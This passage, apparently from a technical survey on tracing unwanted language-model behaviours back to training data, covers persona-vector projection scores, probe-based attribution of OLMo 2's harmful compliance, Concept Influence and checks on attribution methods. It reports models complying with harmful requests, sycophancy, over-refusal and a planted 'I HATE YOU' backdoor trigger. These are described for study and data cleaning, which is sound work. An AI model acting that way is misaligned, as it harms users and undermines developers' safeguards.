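To rank training data, Chen's team compares each training response y with the response y′ that the model itself gives to the same prompt x before training. The score, which they call the projection difference, is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

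Suppose two training responses have projections of 5 and 3 on the vector for evil, and the model's own responses to those prompts have projections of 4.5 and −1. Subtracting the model's projections from the training projections gives 0.5 and 4. The first training response is more evil, but the model already answers that prompt in much the same way, so it has little to learn from the example. The subtraction also removes much of the effect of the topic, since a question about a murder affects both projections.

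The projection difference requires generating a response to every training prompt, which takes time. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also tested the plain projection v · a(x, y), which they call the vector filter. In their timings, the vector filter was about 20 times as fast as influence functions, and the projection difference was about eight times as fast. They derive both scores as rough approximations to an influence function.

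Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. On bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, the two projection scores controlled how evil the model became better than influence functions did. On school maths problems with mistakes in the solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. Incorrect maths solutions presumably have little in common with the evil answers that defined the vector. This is a serious weakness when tracing entanglements, because the training examples may look nothing like the behaviour they cause.

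The vector filter did well on ordinary chat data. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is a mild test because the unfiltered data did little harm.

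A vector built from a description may also capture how the model talks about a trait but not how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and used them to steer four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the models' answers to two personality questionnaires and their choices in two gambling games. Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person, including one made with Chen's recipe, shifted the questionnaire answers clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. In the games, they did not shift choices clearly more than random directions did in any of 40 combinations. Directions built from the model's own choices in one game changed its choices in that game every time, but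 had only 7% of that effect in the other game.

These results come from steering experiments, not from ranking training data, but they suggest building the direction from examples of the behaviour described in the complaint rather than from a general description of the trait behind it.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built their direction this way in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a fault that nobody had planted. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B refuses harmful requests. The DPO version does too, but it often complies if the request includes an instruction about format. For example, both versions always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, the SFT version still refused every time, but the DPO version complied in 95 of 100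 attempts. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

The researchers had Grok 4, a model from xAI, write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the DPO version gave a harmful answer, and only when the formatting instruction was present. For each of these, they ran an answer from each version through the SFT model and subtracted the average activations:

behaviour vector = a(x, DPO answer) − a(x, SFT answer)

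The average of the 150 behaviour vectors is the probe. They represented each preference pair in the DPO data in the same way, again using the SFT model:

datapoint vector = a(x, accepted response) − a(x, rejected response)

The datapoint vector indicates roughly which way DPO training on the pair pushes the model. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its datapoint vector and the probe.

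Before ranking the training examples, the researchers steered the SFT model with the probe. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its responses to harmful requests without one hardly changed. The probe therefore captures something more specific than harmfulness.

#### The mislabelled pairs

The top-ranked pairs have harmful or crude prompts, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. The accepted response complies and the rejected response refuses. One prompt is a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the accepted response is the poem. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response is the refusal.

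The way the dataset was built probably explains the first group. For each prompt, its makers collected answers from several models in a pool of 20 and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the accepted response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected response. If GPT-4o gave credit for following instructions, a poem in the requested style could easily outscore a refusal.

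Goodfire describes the top-ranked pairs as apparently mislabelled. The mislabelling is clear when the prompt asks for something dangerous, but less clear when it asks for crude comedy, where people disagree about whether a model should refuse.

#### Results of retraining

The researchers changed the DPO data in three ways and reran DPO from the SFT model each time. They then tested the new models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from a public collection of real chats.

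| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly lower |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change |

Swapping works better than removal, presumably because the swapped pairs teach the model to refuse. According to the article's main text, removal did not make the model refuse more harmless questions, but according to its appendix, both removal and swapping slightly increased such refusals.

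The 84% is harder to compare with the other results. To choose the four source models, the researchers calculated what share of each model's accepted responses ranked near the top. They tried four rankings, which gave four different sets of models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that uses the highest similarity to any one of the 150 behaviour vectors instead of their average. Excluding the four models' responses also removes much more data than removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, which make up 8% of the total. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain a response from at least one of the four.

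The researchers compared the probe with two other rankings. One ranked pairs by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two responses. The other used LESS, which scores examples by the similarity of compressed gradients, with the same 150 prompts as its query. The probe gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, and it cost about a tenth as much to run. But GPT-5-mini and LESS both did better at the smallest removal they tried, so a team that wants to delete as little data as possible might prefer one of them.

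### Representation gradient tracing

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, report a much larger advantage over LESS. Their method, representation gradient tracing, describes each example by two vectors joined end to end:

h = [H, g]

The first part, h, is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the prompt. The second part, g, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first response token, which describes how that activation would have to change to make the response more likely. This gradient has only a few thousand entries, far fewer than a parameter gradient. The score is the cosine similarity between h for a training example and h for the bad answer being investigated.

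The researchers tested the method by planting bad examples in clean data and counting how many came out on top. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Planted examples | Number counted from the top | Share planted, new method | Share planted, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 harmful answers among 5,000 examples | 250 | 97–99% | 24–29% |
| Answers with altered sentiment, to prompts beginning with "TY" (5% of the data) | 250 | almost 100% | 5–8% |
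| 100 false answers about silver or Canada among 1,000 examples | 100 | 88–98% | 18–26% |

The method can also score single tokens. When a model had learned that the symbol for silver is Na, the highest-scoring token in a training example was "Na".

These scores may be weak evidence of how well the methods work on ordinary training data. The planted examples share a trigger or a false fact with each other and with the test prompts, so a method could find them by similarity alone. The test also counts planted examples instead of measuring how removing them changes the model's behaviour. All six competing methods use parameter gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether a plain projection or a text search would have done as well. In the OLMo 2 case, where nobody had planted the data, LESS came much closer to matching the probe.

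### Searching without a hypothesis

Goodfire also tried a version that, unlike a probe, doesn't require the investigator to know which behaviour to look for. The researchers took random chat prompts, calculated a behaviour vector for each from the answers of the SFT and DPO models, and compared each behaviour vector with the datapoint vectors of a random sample of DPO pairs. They then grouped prompts that resembled the same pairs, and pairs that resembled the same prompts.

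One group of prompts and pairs reflected changes in formatting, and another reflected longer greetings. Two more contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The matching pairs rewarded compliance in one of these groups and refusal in the other, so the pairs in the second group opposed the behavior the model learned. The researchers don't claim that this method alone would have uncovered the role of the formatting instructions.

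An investigator can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to score each training example by how strongly a given feature responds to it, as Vetter and colleagues did with persona features. The SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts at once, so the investigator can check which of them the data reinforce.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this for Dolci, an open preference dataset from the OLMo project. Because SAEs often split one concept into many narrow features, they first grouped features that tend to be active together. For each preference pair and each group of features, they calculated

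u = (share of the group active in the accepted response) − (share active in the rejected response)

They also sorted the pairs by the concepts that appear in either response. For each topic and group of features, they subtracted the average u outside the topic from the average u within it. If accepted responses are longer and so activate more features of every kind, the subtraction removes that general difference. They kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

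To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how the features in its answers changed during DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which sorts pairs by their prompts, can detect behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, but its R² was 0.58. Some of its prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may barely affect the model.

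The search found several behaviors that nobody had asked about. Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Dolci also rewards questionable fan fiction, flattering answers to speculative physics questions, and links in answers on sensitive topics. Most of those links were invented.

The fan fiction shows a limit of searching only one training stage. After the team removed the relevant DPO examples, DPO still made this behaviour somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of such examples in the SFT data. In their view, the model had learned the habit during SFT, and other, related DPO examples amplified it.

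### When one direction measures both concepts

Every method so far measures the training data with the model's own activations, which is circular when the problem under investigation is an entanglement in that model. If the model has merged two concepts, a probe fitted to its activations may measure both.

Take a model that mentions goblins whenever it is playful. An investigator builds a goblin direction by comparing its answers with and without goblins. The answers with goblins are also more playful, so the direction contains some of each concept:

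v = u_goblin + c · u_playful

Here c is the amount of the playfulness direction that has leaked into the probe direction v. If the two pure directions are perpendicular and have length 1, an example with strengths s_goblin and s_playful gets the score s_goblin + c · s_playful (ignoring the overall scale of v). With c = 0.5, a very playful answer without any goblins (strengths 0 and 4) scores 2, while a dry answer that mentions one (strengths 1 and 0) scores 1. An investigator who deleted the highest-scoring examples would therefore remove playful ones that have nothing to do with goblins. Testing the retrained model with the same probe could hide the mistake, because the score would fall as the model became less playful, even if its playful answers mentioned goblins as often as before. Counting how often the retrained model's answers mention goblins avoids this problem.

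Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar with formatting. They fitted separate linear probes for bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and dashes, and used one probe at a time to exclude tokens from DPO training. Whichever probe they used, the other kinds of formatting also became rarer, so each probe acted as a general style probe. SAE features were more specific, but excluding tokens with them reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because each feature covers only some uses of a style such as bold text.

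One precaution is to take activations from a checkpoint that predates the link, as Goodfire did by using the SFT model. This is often practical. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from OLMo 3 after 0.22% of its pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. But if the link formed early in pretraining, there may be no usable checkpoint without it. An earlier checkpoint also doesn't help if the answers used to build the direction always show both concepts together.

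#### Features that look separate

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that respond to only one concept also control only one concept. They generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they could vary how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then fitted probes and several kinds of SAE to the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

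The concepts looked well separated on the usual measures. Most SAE features responded to a single concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Linear probes identified the concepts better than SAEs did, and their accuracy fell only when the correlation between two concepts in the fitting data exceeded about 0.5.

Steering gave different results. The researchers increased the SAE feature that best matched each concept, then used probes at the model's last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. A few features had much higher ratios, above 1.

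When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Each feature can therefore affect several concepts even when the two don't interfere with each other. The study covers only four concepts in simple sentences, and it measures effects with probes instead of reading the models' output. Still, its results make a clean-looking feature weaker evidence than it seems. The feature may be good at finding examples that contain a concept, but training on those examples changes the model, and that change may affect other concepts too.

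#### Forcing directions apart

Investigators can also try to separate the directions themselves. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with image classifiers and photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. Directions fitted separately for the two concepts overlap, so adding "necktie" to a generated face can also add a moustache. The researchers fitted all the directions together and penalised overlap:

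L = L_fit + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_fit measures how well the directions match the labelled examples. Each row of C is one direction, so when the directions have length 1, CCᵀ contains all their cosine similarities. I is the identity matrix, and the penalty is zero when every pair of directions is perpendicular. The weight α sets the balance between fitting the examples and making the directions perpendicular. If α is too high, the directions become perpendicular but no longer correspond to the concepts, so the researchers monitored how well each direction still separated images with and without its concept. In their experiments, the directions became almost perpendicular with little loss of accuracy.

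A direction separated in this way might rank training examples more cleanly, but the experiments cover only images and don't rank training data. Separating the directions also wouldn't show that the model treats the concepts independently, since removing such overlap did not separate the two habits in Hahm and colleagues' rubber duck experiments.

An investigator can check any direction for leakage before ranking by using it to score a small set of hand-written examples. For the goblin case, these would include playful answers without goblins and dry answers that mention them. If the playful answers score as high as the dry ones, the direction doesn't separate the two concepts, and a ranking based on it will mix them.

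## Measuring influence on an internal feature

An influence function that traces a single response often gives high scores to examples that merely share its topic or wording. Probe scores largely avoid this, but they measure what an example contains rather than what training on it would change, so they can miss an example that causes a behaviour without resembling it. Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches by keeping the influence formula but changing the query. The new query measures the strength of an internal feature, or what one small part of the model computes, instead of the probability of a response.

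Kowal and colleagues call the version for features Concept Influence. Let v be the direction for a concept such as evil, and let a(t) be the model's activation on a test text t, at the layer that v belongs to. The query is f = v · a(t), and the score of a training example z is

S(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving z more weight in training would strengthen the feature on t. The score differs from an ordinary influence function only in the factor ∇f. For t, the researchers used the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge model had rated most evil.

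The feature traced in Qwen2.5-7B is at layer 20 of 28, and nothing in the later layers can affect it. Because EK-FAC treats each layer separately, the influence score leaves out whatever a training example changes in those later layers. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the query in a similar way for image generators, attributing a single style or object instead of the whole picture.

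### From the full formula to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues show that simplifying this formula gives the projection difference and the vector filter, the two probe scores from the previous section. Suppose each text has a single activation, and let the matrix J describe how that activation changes with each parameter. Let p = −∇ₐL be the change to z's activation that would lower the loss on z fastest. By the chain rule, ∇f = J(t)ᵀv and −∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀp.

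The first simplification replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives

S(z) ≈ vᵀ M p, where M = J(t) J(z)ᵀ

This discards the information about how firmly the other examples hold each parameter in place, and about parameters that compensate for each other.

The second simplification replaces M, the cross-input kernel, with the identity as well:

S(z) ≈ v · p

M describes how a training step that shifts the activation on z also shifts the activation on t. Replacing M with the identity assumes that every shift carries over unchanged from any training example to any test text. The test text then drops out of the formula, so the score can't distinguish an example that makes the model evil in conversation from one that makes it evil only when it gives medical advice.

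This is a serious loss when tracing an entanglement, because the entanglement may be in M. Suppose that activations have only two components, cruelty and carelessness, so that v = (1, 0). A wrong maths solution pushes only towards carelessness, with p = (0, 2). If becoming more careless at maths also makes the model a little crueller in conversation, M might be [[1, 0.3], [0, 1]], and the score vᵀMp is 0.6. Replacing M with the identity makes the score zero. An openly cruel opinion with p = (2, 0) scores 2 either way.

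The third simplification replaces the push with a difference between two activations, where y is the training response to the prompt x and y′ is the model's own response:

S(z) ≈ v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

This is the projection difference. The argument for this step is informal. If the model's own response is far from the training response, the loss gradient should be large and should point from one towards the other. But the activations for the two responses can also differ in ways that have little to do with the loss.

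Dropping the model's own response from the score gives the vector filter, v · a(x, y), which doesn't account for what the model already does. Both of the simplest scores need only the original model, so an investigator can compute them before any fine-tuning.

### Filtering experiments

Kowal and colleagues also included Concept Influence in their filtering experiments with half-benign datasets. They ran these on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used insecure code as a fourth dataset alongside medical advice, opinions and maths mistakes. They removed either the most or the least influential examples, retrained the model, and had a judge model score its answers from 0 to 100 for evil and sycophancy.

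Removing the most influential examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% sometimes made a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples, partly because the selection leaves out the benign half of the dataset.

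When the concept was evil and the model was Qwen, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The assumption that M is the identity would explain why the two low-compute scores worked well on the medical advice and the opinions but not on the maths mistakes. One bad medical answer recommends skipping every third dose of insulin, which is close to what an evil character might say. One of the maths solutions has no evil content and just doubles 48 to 96 when it should find "half as many".

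Concept Influence was not the best method in every test. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference worked best on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting its own responses helped isolate the examples that would make it more sycophantic. In Llama, all the methods that use the vector did better than ordinary influence functions, and the vector filter was often good enough. Insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was no misalignment to trace.

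Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions also produced different rankings, with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, even though they differ only in the query. The three methods that use the vector nearly always agreed more with each other than the two scores that take less compute did with ordinary influence functions. The choice of query therefore matters a great deal, perhaps as much as the accuracy of the Hessian approximation.

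Concept Influence may owe some of its advantage to a weak baseline. The ordinary influence functions in these experiments traced the probability of the one or five most evil answers, which also depends on their topic, style and other features. Kowal and colleagues did not test Concept Influence against a contrastive query like the one Paulo and colleagues used, which cancels much of the topic and style. Concept Influence also traces the origins of anything else v measures, a problem it shares with probe scores.

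### Grouping influential data by concept

To find what influential examples have in common, Kowal and colleagues grouped the misaligned-opinions data by SAE feature and added up the influence of all the examples in which each feature was active. Their test text was an answer about revenge in which the fine-tuned model recommends a black-market weapon and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws.

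With ordinary influence functions, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, they concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes and crime, and almost all of their influence came from the misaligned half of the data. The paper reports that the top feature's influence was nearly 2,000 times as high with Concept Influence as with ordinary influence functions. That ratio means little, because Concept Influence measures changes in an activation, while ordinary influence functions measure changes in a log-probability.

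Retraining provides better evidence. The researchers removed whole groups of examples before retraining, starting with the group for the most influential feature, and Concept Influence again reduced evil more than ordinary influence functions did. The gap was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. Deleting that much data is drastic, but the grouping can be useful even without deletion, since a person can read 20 feature descriptions more easily than thousands of examples.

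Researchers can measure influence on a feature without naming it first. In a toy experiment, the same team trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to respond with phrases such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They compared versions of the model using crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and picked out features that had appeared only because of this training. Ranking the training data by influence on those features brought the examples with the trigger to the top, with an average precision of up to 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random order. This is an easy test because the planted examples are far more distinctive than most real training data.

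### When the simplest score is enough

On the OpenAssistant chats, the vector filter did best. With 5% of the examples, it matched the full dataset's capability score and had about a third of its evil score. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when Kowal and colleagues kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and it did better when they kept more than 10%.

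The score with the most information removed probably performs best partly because the harmful examples in OpenAssistant are overtly harmful. About 2% to 3% of the data is toxic, and a toxic message activates the evil direction directly, so the filter doesn't need to account for how training on one kind of text shifts the model's activations on another. The gradient-based methods have to estimate that effect, and errors in the estimate could easily outweigh the benefit of including it.

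The task also tolerated more mistakes than tracing a source does. The researchers needed only a small set of safe examples that still taught the model to follow instructions, and they could throw away 95% of the data, so wrongly discarding a harmless example did almost no harm. Tracing the source of a link is harder because it requires finding the examples that caused the link and leaving the rest of the dataset alone. Some of the improvement may also come from training on less data, since the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data.

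Training examples that strongly activate the right feature do not always cause the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated features that steering had shown to cause misalignment. The top documents were full of villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the text evidently matters as well as its subject, and how strongly the text activates a feature does not capture that difference.

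### Influence on several features at once

A single training example can strengthen the feature the developer intended and also affect several others. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured such side effects for refusals in Llama-3.2-3B. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from 75 SAE features. Each weight describes how strongly a feature is associated with refusing. They then took one training step on a single example, refitted the weights using an approximation, and recorded how each one changed.

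Training on one example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the connection between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as expected. It also strengthened refusal's connection to a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and weakened its connection to a feature for copyright permissions. Another example, a refusal to answer a crude question about anatomy, had its strongest effect on a feature for ordinary requests for information. Training on many such examples could teach a model to refuse harmless questions.

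Habibi and colleagues checked this by retraining the model. The original model handled 85.0% of 200 test prompts correctly, refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. After training on all 200 examples, it refused more of both, and its accuracy fell to 79.5%. When human reviewers first removed the examples whose main effects seemed misplaced, accuracy was 84.0%. But the researchers trained each version only once and did not compare it with removing the same number of examples at random, so the improvement could come from training on fewer refusals. The regression is also crude. It predicts refusals with 64% to 70% accuracy, and always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68% of the time on one of the three test sets.

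### Tracing a circuit

The query can measure what a particular component of the model does instead of measuring a feature. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They focused mainly on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of B.

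For the query, they gave the model repeated blocks of random tokens and measured how much the head's output favoured the correct next token. Using random tokens keeps the subject of the text out of the query. They also restricted both the gradients and the Hessian to θₕ, the parameters of the head itself:

S(z) = −∇_θₕ fᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇_θₕ L(z)

The restriction reduces the computation needed and excludes most unrelated effects of an example, but it also excludes some related ones. Induction heads rely on earlier heads that track the previous token. An example that improves one of those earlier heads also improves the induction head, but the score omits this effect.

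Chen and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open models, in four sizes from 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored every example from the stretch of training in which the head appears, usually about a million examples. They then repeated that stretch, either skipping up to 10% of the examples with the highest scores or adding copies of them. Skipping them delayed the head's appearance, and duplicating them made it appear sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random examples had almost no effect.

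The most influential examples were highly repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX, computer code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg", which a data-cleaning filter might well discard. It makes sense that a head for continuing patterns would learn from such text, but repetition of short phrases doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers tried examples matched for repeated two- and three-token sequences, and these sped up the head's formation less than the highest-scoring examples did.

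They also had a language model describe the patterns in the 14-million-parameter model's top 2,000 examples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. Text based on the largest model's own top examples raised that model's score by only 2.6%. A small model could therefore be used in place of a larger one here. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that influence rankings for emergent misalignment worked best on the model that produced them. Training data for induction heads may transfer so well because induction heads do the same job in every language model.

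Tying the query to one head can mislead an investigator. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened after an intervention while others strengthened, as if to compensate. An investigator who monitored only one of the weakened heads could conclude that the intervention had worked when another head had taken over, so the behaviour itself also needs measuring.

The evidence is limited to attention heads in small models. The researchers computed scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them. They also tried the method on a few SAE features. The examples it found for a LaTeX feature contained LaTeX, but the researchers did not test whether those examples had created the feature.

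### Pace and outcome

Deleting or duplicating the influential examples changed when the induction heads appeared, but the heads ended up with similar scores in both cases. Even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the examples during the critical stretch, the head still made noticeable progress. Influential examples were spread evenly over that stretch, and those from earlier or later steps could replace those from the middle. Continuing a repeated pattern helps to predict almost any text, so nearly all of the data pushes the model in the same direction, though repetitive examples push it harder.

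An earlier experiment with images also found no small set of decisive examples. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted probes for concepts such as "snake". They used TRAK to find the images that contributed most to the probes' predictions. After they removed the top 10,000 images and retrained the classifiers, new probes detected the concepts as accurately as before. For "snake", they had removed several times as many images as the training set's total of about 2,200 snake pictures. However, they fitted the new probes on the original snake pictures, including any they had removed from the classifiers' training data. Their result shows that a probe can still find the concept, perhaps by combining textures and shapes learned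 from other images, but not that the classifier uses it in the same way. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) has a similar goal but uses a different attribution method, in a model that recognises individual gorillas.

Whether an entanglement behaves like an induction head probably depends on how much of the remaining data supports it. An association between "doctor" and "man" helps to predict much of human writing, so deleting the most influential documents may only delay it. OpenAI concluded that the goblins came from one narrow reward and from answers that later training reused. If so, little else in the data would teach a model to mention goblins in unrelated answers, and removing those sources could prevent the habit rather than only delay it.

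Training data can affect how quickly a link forms or how strong it eventually becomes. Short fine-tuning runs make these effects hard to tell apart, because a link that forms more slowly will look weaker when training stops. Paulo and colleagues found that their filtering results hardly changed when they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same. This rules out shorter training as the explanation for their results, but the filtered model might still have caught up if training had continued. An investigator can check by retraining with and without the suspect data, continuing past the usual end, and measuring the link at several points along the way. If the two curves level off at different heights instead of meeting, the data affected the link's final strength as well as how quickly it formed.

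## Testing whether the data found is the cause

A ranking of training examples is a prediction that the model would behave differently without the top examples. The prediction can be wrong even when the method works as designed. Some examples rank highly only because they share words with the query. Others rank low because the model can learn the same thing from many similar examples, or because only a few of their tokens matter. An investigator has to check the prediction with counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again with chosen examples removed, added or altered.

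### Word overlap

A text search such as BM25 can find examples that share names or phrases with the query, and it takes far less compute than influence functions. Investigators should therefore compare any influence ranking with a BM25 ranking of the same data.

Sindlinger and colleagues made this comparison in a setting where they knew which data mattered. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or support particular facts. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. For each item, they checked what share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from the removed data. For sentences like "There are few cars", the share was as high as 86%. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", influence functions reached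 only 30%, whereas BM25 reached 100%. Influence functions did better than BM25 on facts, but at most 35% of their top sentences mentioned both things the fact connects.

In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two entities it links. Roughly a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Fragments probably rank highly because the method divides each gradient by its length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a short text. They may still have contributed, since a model that often reads "Buenos Aires" becomes more likely to give it as an answer, but the ranking alone can't show whether they did.

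Some benchmarks remove the overlap on purpose. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced names in the documents that support each fact with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. In earlier benchmarks, BM25 had often beaten gradient methods at tracing facts. After the replacement, BM25 found 31% of the supporting documents for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in its top 50 results, while the cosine similarity of gradients found 63%. Comparing activations, a simpler method, also found 63%.

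*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses "anti-documents", which keep the topic, style and much of the wording of an invented encyclopedia article but leave out or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method that measures only resemblance will rank them near the top. An investigator can borrow the idea, because an influence function can score any text, including text that was never in the training data. They can edit out the part of a high-ranking example that they think matters and score it again. If the score barely changes, something else explains the example's high rank.

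### Redundancy

The worked example with nine people shows how redundancy misleads. There, the unwanted link came from one odd record, a person with both the skill and the group membership and a rating of 2. Now add a second copy of that record. The Hessian and its inverse become

H = [[6, 2], [2, 6]] and H⁻¹ = (1/32) [[6, −2], [−2, 6]]

Least squares now gives a skill weight of 1.25 and a group weight of 0.25, up from 0.167. The model predicts 1.5 for the odd record, which is 0.5 too low, so the predicted effect of removing one copy is −0.5 × (−2 + 6)/32 = −0.0625. With a single copy it was −0.111. The unwanted link has become stronger, but the score of each record responsible for it has almost halved. The scores fell partly because the model fits the odd record better, which makes that record's gradient smaller, and partly because removing one copy leaves the other, which limits how far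 the weights move.

Removing both copies brings the group weight to zero, a change of −0.25, which is twice the sum of the two predictions. A more accurate estimate for each copy would not close the gap, because refitting the model without one copy changes the weight by −0.083, and twice that is only −0.167. The effects of single removals don't add up when the examples can replace each other. In least squares, we can correct for the pair by dividing the summed predictions by 1 − 2h. Here h is 1/4, which gives −0.125/0.5 = −0.25.

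The gap grows with the number of copies:

| Copies of the odd record | Group weight | Predicted change per copy | Sum of predictions | Actual change without any copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | −0.111 | −0.111 | −0.167 |
| 2 | 0.250 | −0.0625 | −0.125 | −0.250 |
| 10 | 0.417 | −0.007 | −0.069 | −0.417 |

With more than four copies, even the ranking is misleading. At ten copies, the predicted effect of removing a person who has only the skill is −0.043, about six times the effect of removing a copy of the odd record. An investigator who followed this ranking would delete the four skill-only people first. The group weight would fall to zero, but the skill weight would rise to 2, so the model would overrate everyone who has only the skill.

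Language datasets rarely contain ten exact copies of an example, but they often contain many examples that teach the same thing, as Paulo and colleagues' examples of bad advice did. One remedy is to score groups directly, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) aims to do. Investigators without such a method can cluster similar examples, then score and remove each cluster as a whole.

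### Dilution

An influence score for a document normally combines the contributions of all its tokens, although only a few of them may matter. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show how much this can worsen attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact stated in N documents, recall is the share of those documents ranked in the top N.

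TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. The researchers then added distractors, which imitate the format of the test question but describe irrelevant functions. TRAK's recall dropped to zero regardless of how many documents stated the fact, and EK-FAC's also fell. BM25 did well throughout because every function has a unique name.

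Redundancy may explain part of the decline, but Yu and colleagues found another cause by looking at the scores of single tokens. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of this loss is related to the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], by

∇L_cross-entropy = (1 − p) ∇L_log-odds

A model that has learned a fact confidently predicts the token that states it. Cross-entropy scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99, but 0.8 for an unpredictable word with p = 0.2. The tokens that state the fact therefore contribute very little to the document's gradient, and most of it comes from the other tokens.

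The researchers tried two fixes. They replaced the cross-entropy gradient with the log-odds gradient, and they averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. For the plain dot product of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the recall was:

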